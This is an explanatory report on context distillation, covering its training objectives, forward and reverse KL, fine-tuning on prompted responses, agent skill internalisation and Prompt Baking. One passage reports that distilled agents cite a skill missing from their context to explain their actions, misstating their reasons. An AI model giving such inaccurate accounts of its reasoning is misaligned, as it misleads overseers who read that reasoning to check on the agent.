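# Context distillation: how the training objectives differ and how faithfully the result copies the prompted model

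## What context distillation tries to copy

Context distillation trains a language model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. The prompt, called the context $c$, can be a system prompt (standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation), a set of worked examples, a document, or a written description of a skill. The prompted teacher reads $c$ followed by the user's input $x$. The distilled student reads only $x$, and training adjusts its weights until its responses resemble the teacher's. Teacher and student normally start as the same model, which *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) gives as the difference from traditional knowledge distillation, where one model learns from another. After training, the operator can drop the prompt. The student usually still differs somewhat from the teacher, and the size of the difference depends on the training and on which inputs one checks.

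### What a prompt changes

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The software draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the prefix, which is the input plus the response so far. A complete response sampled this way is called a rollout.

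A prompt adds text to the front of the model's input, which changes the logits but not the weights. Suppose a shop gives its support assistant a page of instructions about courtesy, and the first token of a reply then has probability 0.49 of being "Thanks", 0.49 of being "Hello" and 0.02 of being "Yo". Without the instructions, these probabilities would be different. The prompt's whole effect on what the model writes consists of such shifts, over every input and every prefix, and the student has to reproduce them. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) notes that interpretability researchers already measure this effect by how far the model's distribution moves when they add the prompt.

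The usual reason for moving a prompt's effect into the weights is to save computation and memory. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) notes that knowledge kept outside the parameters has to be supplied again with every query. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes the same problem for users who run one task many times with the same long prompt. Storing the processed prompt for reuse saves part of the computation, but the stored activations still take up memory.

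Another reason to distill a prompt is to save space in the context window, which limits how many tokens a model can read at once. In the first experiments with context distillation, the window held 8,192 tokens, and the prompt left about 1,500 for everything else. Windows are much larger now, so saving space matters less, but it still matters for large documents and long agent sessions.

Distillation also makes a behaviour persist whether or not anyone remembers to include the prompt, and *Doc-to-LoRA* names persistent safety and alignment instructions as prime candidates for it. But changing a distilled instruction means training again, whereas people can read a prompt and edit it in a minute. *Encode Once, Answer Many* counts this as the method's main drawback, because each new context needs its own optimisation run, which is too slow for interactive use. Distillation is therefore worthwhile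 mainly where one context serves a great many queries.

### Origin, and the counting example

The term "context distillation" comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers wanted a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and got a fair approximation from an ordinary language model by putting fourteen invented conversations, totaling 4,600 words, before the user's question. They then sought the same behavior without including those conversations in the prompt.

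Fine-tuning a model on the prompt, that is, continuing its training with the prompt as the training text, has a different effect from putting the prompt in its context. Askell and colleagues explained the difference with a toy case. A model prompted with the list 1, 2, …, 63 assigns very high probability to 64 as the next item, then 65, and so on. A model fine-tuned on the same list continues a count with great confidence once someone starts one, but in their experiment no amount of this training taught it that, starting from an empty context, the first tokens should be 64 and 65.

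Fine-tuning on a text $C$ and prompting with it target different distributions. Fine-tuning shifts the model's estimate of $P(X)$, the distribution over texts in general, towards texts like $C$. Prompting leaves that estimate unchanged and uses $P(X \mid C)$, the distribution over what comes after $C$. For example, a model fine-tuned on a page of courtesy instructions becomes more likely to write courtesy instructions, which are not useful to customers.

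Askell and colleagues therefore trained on the prompt's effect. Their loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $p_0$ is the initial model, $p_\theta$ the model in training, $C$ the fixed prompt, and KL a measure of the distance between two distributions, defined below. The texts $X$ come from a large corpus. A student that drove this loss to zero for the counting list would open with 64 on a blank page.

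In practice, they put the prompt in front of text that was half general pre-training data and half questions and answers from Stack Exchange, then ran their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, on it. They stored the model's probabilities at each position and fine-tuned models of every size to match them. The smaller students therefore learned from a larger teacher, whereas in the formula the teacher is the student itself before fine-tuning.

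On Askell and colleagues' test of about two hundred comparisons between better and worse answers, the distilled models did better than models fine-tuned on the prompt. The advantage shrank a good deal when they began the fine-tuned models' prompts with two short example conversations, so the practical case for distillation over plain fine-tuning was strongest when the models ran without any such prompt.

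Several groups developed context distillation at about the same time. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell et al., 2022) lists variants that others had found independently, including one called "prompt injection", a term that now usually means an attack. Its own framework is broader than Askell's because the student may keep a shortened context instead of none. In Xiao and Zhu's description, too, the student reads a simplified instruction while the teacher reads the full one.

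### Why a perfect copy is unlikely

A fixed set of weights can reproduce a prompt's effect for a single token, though this is not obvious. *Learning without training* (Dherin et al., 2025) proves that within one block of a transformer, the architecture of current language models, the effect of a context equals a small change to the weights. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn et al., 2025) extends the proof to modern transformer designs and to whole multi-layer models.

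The construction is short enough to follow. In each block an attention layer gathers information from the earlier text into a vector for the current token, and a small neural network then multiplies that vector by a weight matrix $W$. Let $z$ be the vector without the context and $z_C$ the vector with it. The aim is to get $W z_C$ out of a network that only receives $z$. Add to $W$ the change

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(z_C - z)\,z^\top}{\|z\|^2}$$

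and multiply by $z$. Since $z^\top z = \|z\|^2$, the fraction cancels, and $(W + \Delta W)z = Wz + W(z_C - z) = W z_C$. A further adjustment to the block's output scale accounts for the path that bypasses the network. Goldwaser and colleagues tried this on Gemma 3, a family of small open models from Google, and the patched model without the prompt reproduced the logits of the prompted model almost perfectly.

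The formula depends on $z$, so the patch that is right for one token is wrong for the next. Goldwaser and colleagues therefore recomputed the weights at every step, which saved no computation because each recomputation needed a pass with the context present. Distillation needs a single weight change that works for all tokens and inputs.

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, looked for such a change directly. They collected the token-by-token patches over a set of examples and used least squares to find the single patch that best fits them. The accuracies on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 were as follows.

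| Task | With the prompt | Fixed patch, no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a list of numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Spanish word to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| French word to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Country to capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Looking up one of 32 invented word pairs | 100% | 91% |

Performance on addition is unchanged, while performance on the capitals drops by more than thirty points. Performance on the invented word pairs also fell sharply when the question was worded differently from the one used to compute the patch. Context distillation could do better, since it trains by gradient descent on far more data and can change the weights in ways that a least-squares fit cannot. But these results give a reason to expect that it will still miss part of a prompt's effect, because one fixed change has to replace many token-specific ones, and this averaging works better for some prompts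 than for others.

### Forward and reverse KL

If the copy is imperfect, it matters how one scores the imperfection. Nearly all of this literature uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same tokens,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. KL is not symmetric, because the weights in the sum come only from the first distribution. Let $p_T$ be the teacher's distribution and $p_S$ the student's. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p_T\|p_S)$, averages over the teacher's tokens and is large when the student gives little probability to tokens the teacher would often generate. Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p_S\|p_T)$, averages over the student's tokens and is large when the student often generates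 tokens the teacher almost never would.

The shop assistant shows how far the two can disagree. Take the prompted teacher's first token as above, and two imperfect students.

| | "Thanks" | "Hello" | "Yo" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | – | – |
| Student A | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Student B | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.40 |

Student A has the lower forward KL and student B has the lower reverse KL, so the two measures disagree about which is the better copy. Student B gives "Hello" a probability of only 0.08 where the teacher gives it 0.49, which adds $0.49 \times \ln(0.49/0.08) \approx 0.89$ nats to B's forward KL, partly offset by a negative term for "Thanks". Student A gives "Yo" a probability of 0.33 where the teacher gives it 0.02, which adds $0.33 \times \ln(0.33/0.02) \approx 0.93$ nats to A's reverse KL. The shop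 would presumably choose B, because A greets about a third of customers with "Yo". Someone who wanted the teacher's full variety of answers, for instance to sample many and keep the best, might prefer A.

Researchers call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the distribution. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) illustrates this by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with several peaks. Minimising forward KL spreads the curve over all the peaks and the empty stretches between them, while minimising reverse KL puts it on one peak. The direction matters only because the student doesn't match the teacher exactly. If it did, both divergences would be zero.

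The same tendency appears in real training runs. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it. This held for every teacher tested, whether the teacher or the student had written the training responses. In the toy example, the teacher's entropy is 0.78 nats, student A's is 1.10 and student B's is 0.38.

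### From one token to a whole response

People care about whole responses, but Xiao and Zhu note that summing over all possible output sequences is computationally infeasible. With the $2^{16}$-token vocabulary that Askell and colleagues used, there are $2^{160}$ different ten-token responses.

An identity called the chain rule gets around this. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm in the KL turns the product into a sum. Collecting terms gives

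$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(y \mid c,x)\,\|\,p_S(y \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T}\left[\sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid c,x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. In words, the KL between whole responses is the expected sum of the token-level KLs along prefixes drawn from the first distribution. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, state it for sequence models in general. To estimate the left-hand side one samples some responses, computes the exact token-level KL at each prefix, and adds up. Amini and colleagues proved that this estimate is unbiased and never noisier than the simpler one that averages the log-ratio of whole responses, which can even come out negative.

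Forward and reverse KL compare the student with the teacher on different prefixes, because each uses text drawn from its first distribution. In forward KL that distribution is the teacher, so the comparison covers only prefixes the teacher would write. If the student, generating on its own, makes a mistake at the fifth token, forward KL counts the mistake at that token but puts little or no weight on what the student does afterwards. Reverse KL draws from the student, so it also compares the two models on the tokens that follow the student's mistakes.

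Sampling from the student also makes reverse KL harder to optimise. The student's early tokens determine the later prefixes, so changing the weights changes both the token-level distances and the prefixes at which they are measured. Tang and Munos show that common implementations, which simply add up token-level losses, leave out the effect on the prefixes and so follow at best a partial gradient of the sequence-level KL. The problem does not arise with responses from a fixed teacher, because those prefixes do not depend on the student's weights.

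A KL figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a sum over the response or an average per token, because a steady difference of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 3 nats over 300 tokens.

### Four choices in every recipe

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, wrote down a single objective for distilling a strong model into a weaker one in which the ingredients stay separate. With the context added on the teacher's side it becomes

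$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \rho(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D\big(p_T(\cdot \mid c,x,y_{<t}),\; p_S(\cdot \mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Everyone who builds a context distillation recipe has to fill in this formula, and doing so takes four decisions.

The first choice is which inputs $x$ to train on. Askell and colleagues used general text. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) used medical questions and safety questions, with a system prompt written for each set. *Doc-to-LoRA* warns against choosing inputs too narrowly, because training on a single question about a context risks overfitting. It defines internalising the context as an objective that does not depend on any one question.

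$\rho$ is the source of the responses. Training is off-policy when they come from something other than the student, usually the prompted teacher, and on-policy when the current student generates them and the teacher only scores each token. The original recipe, from Askell and colleagues, instead used text from a corpus, which neither model had generated. The chain rule therefore doesn't apply, and their loss is a forward KL at each token but not the forward KL between whole responses.

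Context distillation also requires choosing how much of the teacher's distribution to use at each prefix. Using only the token the teacher produced makes the training ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The student can instead be trained to match the teacher's probabilities for only the most probable tokens, or for every token in the vocabulary.

The last choice is the KL direction, which enters through $D$. Off-policy training usually uses forward KL, and on-policy training usually uses reverse KL. Piskorz and colleagues give two reasons for this habit. The pairings appear naturally in the chain rule, and a single sampled token gives an unbiased estimate of forward KL if it comes from the teacher, or of reverse KL if it comes from the student. Neither reason requires these pairings when the full distributions are available, because one can then compute either KL at any prefix, regardless of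 which model generated it. Both Piskorz and colleagues and *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) tested the opposite pairings. Many comparisons between recipes change two or three of these settings at once, which makes it hard to tell which setting produced the result.

### The fidelity gap

The fidelity gap is the difference that remains between the prompted teacher and the distilled student. Its size depends on the inputs and on the measure used, such as KL divergence, test scores or human ratings.

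In Askell and colleagues' experiments, the gap between the prompted and distilled models depended on how it was measured. Their continuations of harmless sentence openings scored about the same for toxicity. But contractors who chatted with both models and picked the better reply chose the prompted model about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues called weak evidence of some degradation.

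The choice of inputs can matter more than the choice of measure. Researchers usually report KL as an average over a collection of prompts, as Amini and colleagues describe. Suppose the shop's instructions contain a rule about a product recall, and one customer in a hundred asks about it. If a student misses the rule entirely but copies the teacher perfectly on all other questions, its gap could be 2 nats per response on the recall questions and only 0.02 nats on average.

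## Fine-tuning on responses the prompted model wrote

The simplest way to distill a context is to have the prompted teacher write responses and then fine-tune on them as ordinary training text. This procedure, sampled-output fine-tuning, has four steps:

1. Collect inputs $x$ of the kind the student will receive. They need no answers.
2. Put the context $c$ before each input and sample a response $y$ from $p_T(y \mid c,x)$.
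3. Remove the context, which leaves pairs $(x,y)$.
4. Fine-tune the model on the pairs, so that it gives each token of $y$ a higher probability after $x$ and the preceding tokens.

The shop would collect a few thousand customer messages, have the model answer them with the page of instructions in the prompt, and then train on the messages and replies without the page.

Skipping the third step, which removes the prompt from the training inputs, can make the model worse. *P^2O* (2026) describes a method that searches for prompts that help a model solve reasoning problems, then trains the model on the solutions it wrote with their help. When the researchers removed the prompts from the training inputs, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 65.2%. When they left them in, it scored 55.6%, below the 60.5% it reached by reinforcement learning without such prompts, because it had come to depend on a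 prompt that the test did not supply.

### Templates, inputs and an answer extractor

Snell, Klein and Zhong, in *Learning by Distilling Context*, stated the recipe in a form that covers most later versions. The developer supplies four components:

- an input distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which can consist of real unlabelled inputs, strings generated by a rule, or inputs that a language model invents after seeing a few examples;
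- a teacher template $T_T$, which turns an input into a full prompt with instructions, explanations or examples;
- a student template $T_S$, which turns the same input into a shorter prompt, or leaves it as it is;
- an answer extractor $f$, which cuts the teacher's output down to the part the student should learn.

Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T(\cdot \mid T_T(x))}\big[\log p_S(f(y) \mid T_S(x))\big]$$

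If $T_S$ leaves the input alone and $f$ keeps the whole output, this is the four-step procedure above.

In their experiments, Snell and colleagues drew 100 tokens from the teacher at each position and trained the student to match the tokens' frequencies, because they considered training on the sampled text alone wasteful and noisy. Their results therefore support the general framework more than they support training on sampled text alone. The models they tested were from 2022 and had at most 11 billion parameters.

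| What the teacher had and the student lacked | Teacher | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions with four examples | 43.4 | 9.0 | 34.7 |
| Four worked database queries | 27.7 | 0.3 | 22.1 |
| Eight worked database queries | 28.2 | 0.3 | 27.9 |
| A scratchpad for 8-digit addition | 93 | 0 | 95 |

The first row averages scores on ten tasks, measured by overlap with a reference answer. The student received only the raw input, with nothing to indicate the task. Distillation closed about three quarters of the gap to the teacher's score, and the student used 11 times fewer tokens at inference.

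For the database queries, a 6.7-billion-parameter code model translated English questions into SQL. Distilling the effect of four or eight examples in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning directly on the same examples, which scored only 13.4% with four and 18.9% with eight. Snell and colleagues also tried to distill more examples than the context window could hold by showing the teacher a random four out of eight each time, but this raised the score only slightly, from 14.2% to 16.2%.

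In the addition experiment, the teacher wrote out its working and the extractor deleted it, so the student was trained to give the sum directly. The student, a small model built only for addition, scored nearly perfectly, while two baselines that used the same worked additions without distillation reached 72% and 61%. On an 11-billion-parameter general model, the same method raised direct addition accuracy only from 1% to 17%, although the teacher got 97% right with a scratchpad.

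Two further experiments show how a student can learn the wrong thing from correct responses. In one, the student had to learn which of four tasks went with which index number. When each task's training inputs were all of one kind, the student learned to recognise the kind of input and largely ignored the number, scoring 68% with the right number and 61% with a wrong one. Mixing the inputs across tasks lowered its score with a wrong number to 16%, as it should be if the student relies on the number. In the other experiment, the prompt stated a changed fact and told the teacher to leave unrelated facts alone. The student applied the new fact to reworded questions slightly better than the teacher did (79 against 73). But on unrelated facts with the same original answer, the score fell from 80 before distillation to 58 for the teacher and 48 for the student, so the student copied the teacher's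 side effect and made it worse.

### What the training loss measures

Fine-tuning on text minimises the average of $-\log p_S(y \mid x)$, which is the cross-entropy between teacher and student. Suppose the responses are unfiltered and come from sampling at temperature 1, meaning that the software uses the softmax probabilities unchanged. Writing $-\log p_S$ as $-\log p_T + \log(p_T/p_S)$ and averaging over the teacher's responses gives

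$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T}\big[-\log p_S(y \mid x)\big] = H(p_T) + \mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,p_S)$$

where $H(p_T)$ is the teacher's entropy. The student's weights do not affect that entropy, so minimising the cross-entropy minimises the forward KL, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also points out for distillation in general.

In the shop example, student A has a cross-entropy of 1.094 nats on the first token and student B has 1.367. Subtracting the teacher's entropy of 0.777 gives their forward KLs, 0.317 and 0.590. A perfect copy would still have a loss of 0.777. The size of the fidelity gap can't be read from the training loss alone, because the loss includes the teacher's entropy.

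### Copying an edited teacher

People rarely train on unfiltered samples at temperature 1. They sample more conservatively, throw away bad responses, or clean up the text. The algebra still holds if we replace $p_T$ with the distribution of the resulting responses, so the student moves towards that distribution instead of the prompted teacher's.

**Decoding.** Sampling at temperature $\tau$ raises every probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales. At $\tau = 0.5$ the shop teacher's probability for "Yo" drops from 0.02 to about 0.0008, which is good for the shop. Greedy decoding, the limit at temperature zero, always takes the most probable token. If "Thanks" has probability 0.50 and "Hello" has 0.48, every training reply to that message opens with "Thanks", and a student that learns this perfectly never opens with "Hello". Its reverse KL from the real teacher is $\ln(1/0.50) \approx 0.69$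 nats, and its forward KL is infinite.

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, measured this sharpening in machine translation, where a small model learned from a larger one. They wanted the student to match the teacher's distribution over whole sentences, but the sum over possible translations was intractable, so they trained it on one translation per sentence. To get a translation close to the teacher's most probable one, they used beam search, which keeps several promising partial translations and returns the best finished one. The student copied the teacher's distribution poorly. It put 16.9% of its probability on its own greedy translation, against 1.3% for the teacher and 0.9% for a student of the same size trained on human translations. Its greedy translations were much better than those of the student trained on human translations (18.9 against 14.7 on BLEU,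 a score for overlap with a reference), but it assigned lower probability to the human translations than that student did.

Fine-tuning a model on its own samples can improve it even with no context to distill, if the sampling settings are altered. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, with altered temperature and truncation, and fine-tuned the same model on the solutions without checking whether they were correct. Qwen3-30B-Instruct went from solving 42.4% of a benchmark's problems to 55.3%. Tuning the original model's decoding settings without fine-tuning recovered only about one point of that gain. The altered sampling must account for the gain, because with plain sampling the student would have started out identical to its teacher and had nothing to learn.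 Researchers who sample this way in a context distillation experiment can easily attribute to the context an improvement that came from the sampling settings.

**Filtering.** If one keeps only the responses that pass some check, the student's target becomes

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p_T(y \mid c,x)\,\mathbf{1}[y\text{ passes}]}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the probability that the teacher's response to $x$ passes. A student that matched $q$ would succeed every time on inputs where the teacher succeeds half the time, which makes it better than the teacher and also different from it. The filter changes the mix of inputs as well. With one attempt per input, a task the teacher solves 90% of the time is nine times as likely to enter the training set as a task it solves 10% of the time, and a task it never solves doesn't enter at all.

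**Dropping the reasoning.** Snell and colleagues' extractor keeps only the final answer from each of the teacher's responses, so the student learns to match the teacher's distribution over final answers rather than over complete responses. It has to reach those answers without writing out the intermediate reasoning. In the addition experiments, its success depended heavily on the model and the amount of training.

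**Removing mentions of the context.** A teacher sometimes refers to its instructions, which makes no sense once they are removed. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a pipeline that trains a small model to grade responses as an expert would. The small model writes gradings with the expert's feedback in its context, and the researchers discard those that mention the feedback. Fine-tuning on the rest recovered about 80% of the performance gap, as much as training on the expert's full gradings.

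### The case for training on text

This recipe is practical because it needs only text from the teacher. Matching the teacher's probabilities requires access to them, as the survey *KD4MT* (2026) notes, and many commercial services do not expose the full distribution. Training on text also works when the teacher and student split words into different tokens.

Fine-tuning on written responses takes fewer resources because the developer can generate the whole dataset in advance and then stop running the teacher. *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (2026) contrasts this with matching distributions, which requires either running the teacher repeatedly during training or storing its outputs beforehand. Stored distributions take up much more space than text. At each position, text needs one token, while a full distribution has a number for every entry in the vocabulary, usually 50,000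 to 100,000 entries according to Snell and colleagues. People can also read the dataset of responses, search it for mistakes and correct it before training.

Training is stable because the responses don't change as the student changes, so a bad update cannot spoil the data for the next one. Kim and Rush also argued in favor of the sharpened target, saying that a small student may do better if it uses its capacity to model the teacher's most likely outputs rather than the full range. That argument is weaker for context distillation, where the student and teacher are usually the same size.

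### Agents that absorb written skills

Recent evidence for the recipe comes from agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by taking actions and reading the results. Developers often give agents skills, which are written instructions that the agent loads into its context when a task needs them. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training a skill into a model's weights. The main comparison used Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 274 household tasks in the text game ALFWorld. None of the trained models had the skill's instructions in context at test time.

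| Method | Use of the skill in training | Use of task success | Success | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no skill | – | – | 39.4% | – |
| Untrained, skill in context | – | – | 67.5% | – |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's runs | Teacher reads it | Filter | 83.9% | 1.26 |
| Same, mentions of the skill masked | Teacher reads it | Filter | 85.0% | 1.25 |
| Same, mentions rewritten | Teacher reads it | Filter | 85.4% | 1.25 |
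| On-policy self-distillation | Teacher reads it | None | 0.0% | 3.46 |
| Skill-SD | Teacher reads it | Reward | 88.3% | 9.26 |
| Skill0 | Gradually withdrawn | Reward | 81.0% | 19.14 |
| GRPO | None | Reward | 92.0% | 5.65 |

In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student but with the skill in context, and it scores the student's runs. Skill-SD adds a self-distillation loss, with a weight of 0.001, to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards successful runs relative to other attempts at the same task.

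Fine-tuning came within about three points of Skill-SD in a seventh of the time, but the two were not trained under the same conditions. Fine-tuning used only successful runs, 1,213 out of 1,920, so it had information about task success that plain self-distillation lacked. Its training time also leaves out generating those runs. On a shopping benchmark, generating the same number took 9.8 GPU-hours, roughly equal to 1.25 hours of training on eight GPUs, so a fair total might be double the figure in the table and still far below Skill-SD's. Skill-SD owes much of its score to the reward, since GRPO did better with no skill and no distillation. Plain on-policy self-distillation collapsed to zero, which is a reason to be wary of it, but the result comes from one run with one set of hyperparameters. Every method had a single training run, and three points on 274 tasks is nine tasks.

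Liu, He and colleagues ran a separate control that helps distinguish the effect of the skill from the effect of keeping only successful runs. The model scored 54.7% after fine-tuning on 773 successful runs it had produced without the skill, and 82.5% after fine-tuning on the same number of successful skill-guided runs. Training on successful runs without the skill therefore accounts for about 15 of the 43 points the model gained from fine-tuning on skill-guided runs, and the skill accounts for most of the rest.

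None of this makes the student a faithful copy. The same paper lets one compare the prompted model with the plain fine-tuned student on three benchmarks and two model sizes:

| Benchmark and model | No skill | Skill in context | Student, no skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 4B | 39.4% | 67.5% | 83.9% |
| ALFWorld, 9B | 48.2% | 65.3% | 82.8% |
| WebShop (online shopping), 4B | 6.8% | 30.2% | 39.2% |
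| WebShop, 9B | 6.6% | 30.6% | 46.8% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles), 4B | 2.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| ARC-AGI-1, 9B | 7.0% | 32.5% | 27.5% |

In four of the six settings, the student scores 9 to 17.5 points higher than the prompted model it is meant to imitate. A filter that removes failures would have this effect. On the grid puzzles, the student only matches the prompted model or scores below it. Higher scores are useful if the aim is to finish tasks, but they are part of the fidelity gap if the aim is to reproduce the prompted model, including its failures.

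Faithful copying was sometimes unwelcome, because the student also repeated the teacher's references to a skill that was not in its own context. The teacher referred to the skill in between 18% and 75% of its successful runs, and after fine-tuning the student referred to the missing guidance in between 12% and 46% of its test runs. One student opened a household task with "According to the skills, I should first locate the desklamp". The student's actions are often sensible, but it misstates why it took them, which is a problem for anyone who reads the reasoning to check on the agent.

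Asking the teacher not to mention the skill raised the share of ALFWorld runs with such references from 38.9% to 51.9%, partly because the teacher now discussed the prohibition. Training a small classifier to find sentences with these references, then leaving those sentences out of the loss, reduced the references by 72% to 95% without a statistically significant change in task success, even though this masked at most 1.2% of the training tokens on the 4B models. Masking a similar share of randomly chosen sentences on WebShop did not help. Subsequent reinforcement learning did not fix the problem either, since a reward for success does not penalise an invented reference.

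Liu, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCore*, applied the idea to logs of real use. They wanted to train skills into the weights because only 3.2% of 3.35 million agent runs had loaded a skill and then taken further actions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 rated a selection of these runs for quality and each skill for how widely it would apply. For the general skills, the pipeline then deleted the call that loaded the skill, the skill's text and the agent's remarks about it, leaving the task and the later actions. About 10,000 edited runs passed the checks. For every four edited runs, the default recipe adds one with its skill calls intact, so that the model still loads skills that contain private or task-specific information.

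To test the models, Liu, Ai and colleagues cut off 348 runs just before the agent loaded a skill and had the models continue without the skill. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the continuations from 1 to 5.

| Training data | Qwen3-8B, change in score | Qwen2.5-72B, change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Same runs with the skill text left in | +16.4% | −11.7% |
| Skill text removed | +54.4% | +16.0% |
| Skill text removed, plus intact runs (default) | +42.8% | +7.3% |

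The paper's headline gains are 54.4% and 24.8%. Both come from models trained only on edited runs, and the second also needed a doubled dataset. Those models became less likely to load skills when they should. On tasks that call for a specific skill, the 8B model's rate of loading one fell from 50.0% to 13.2%. The default mix restored the rate to 52.6% but produced a smaller improvement.

The first two rows share their source runs, so the difference between them is good evidence that removing the context matters. The evidence on fidelity is much weaker. The test has no condition in which the model reads the skill, so it doesn't measure how close the student came to the prompted teacher. The agents also received recorded tool results instead of live ones, for at most three rounds, and each model had only one training run and one judge.

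### What the text leaves out

One objection to the recipe is that each training token conveys little, because the text records which token the teacher drew but none of the teacher's probabilities. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning in general treats one response as the only right answer, which suppresses valid alternatives the model could otherwise have given.

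The other objection is that every prefix in the training data comes from the teacher, so the student gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. On ALFWorld, where episodes run up to fifty actions, students trained entirely on the teacher's runs still finished more tasks than the teacher. But the game returns a new observation after each action, which can help an agent recover from a mistake, and a model writing a long answer on its own gets no such help.

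## Matching the prompted model's full next-token probabilities

Full-distribution matching, also called logit matching, trains the student to match the prompted teacher's next-token probabilities at the same positions. Fine-tuning on text discards these probabilities.

### One draw against the whole distribution

One pass through the teacher produces logits that give its exact next-token probabilities, whereas sampled text only allows them to be estimated by counting. Suppose the teacher gives "refund" a probability of 0.7 and "exchange" 0.3 after some prefix. After $n$ draws from that prefix, the estimate of 0.7 has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / n}$. This is about 0.046 for 100 draws, so an estimate of 0.62 or 0.78 would not be unusual. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes 2,100 draws. Rare tokens are often missed entirely, since a token with a probability of 0.001 fails to appear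 in 100 draws about 90% of the time.

Ordinary fine-tuning usually gets one draw per prefix. For forward KL, the gradient with respect to the student's logit for token $v$ is

$$p_S(v) - p_T(v)$$

and training moves the logit in the opposite direction. With a single sampled token $y$, the second term becomes 1 if $v = y$ and 0 otherwise. If the student currently gives "refund" 0.5, the full distribution yields a gradient of −0.2 every time. The sampled token yields −0.5 when it is "refund" and +0.5 when it is "exchange", which averages to −0.2. With unfiltered text sampled at temperature 1, the two methods therefore pull the student in the same direction on average, and the full distribution does so with less noise. The noise also matters less as the dataset grows, because similar prefixes come up again and again. The case for using the full distribution is strongest when the dataset is small.

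Matching probabilities also limits the damage from greedy decoding or filtering. These change which prefixes the student is trained on, but the target at each prefix is still the teacher's distribution. Even if the shop trained only on replies that open with "Thanks", the student would still learn that "Hello" was almost as likely.

### How Prompt Baking works

Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Baking*, applied this idea to arbitrary prompts. They put the prompt before a question, let the model write a response, and ran the student on the same question and response without the prompt. In this report's notation, their loss over $N$ responses is

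$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid c, x^{(n)}, y^{(n)}_{<t})\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid x^{(n)}, y^{(n)}_{<t})\big)$$

Each term of the loss compares the two models' probabilities over the vocabulary at one position, and the sampled token only extends the prefix. Because the teacher wrote the responses, the chain rule makes the loss an unbiased estimate of the forward KL between the models' distributions over whole responses, up to the length at which sampling stops.

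The questions $x^{(n)}$ add variety to the training data. They come from a question-answering dataset and need not relate to the prompt. Bhargava and colleagues found that varying the questions made training converge faster to a student that generalised. Nobody has to check or filter the responses.

Training leaves the model's original weights alone and learns a low-rank adapter, usually called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation). An adapter is a small addition to a weight matrix. For a matrix $W$ with $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, the adapted version is

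$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. The number $r$ is the rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. This makes training cheap, and Bhargava and colleagues report that baking a prompt often took as little as five minutes. It also makes it easy to keep the teacher available, since removing the adapter gives back the original model.

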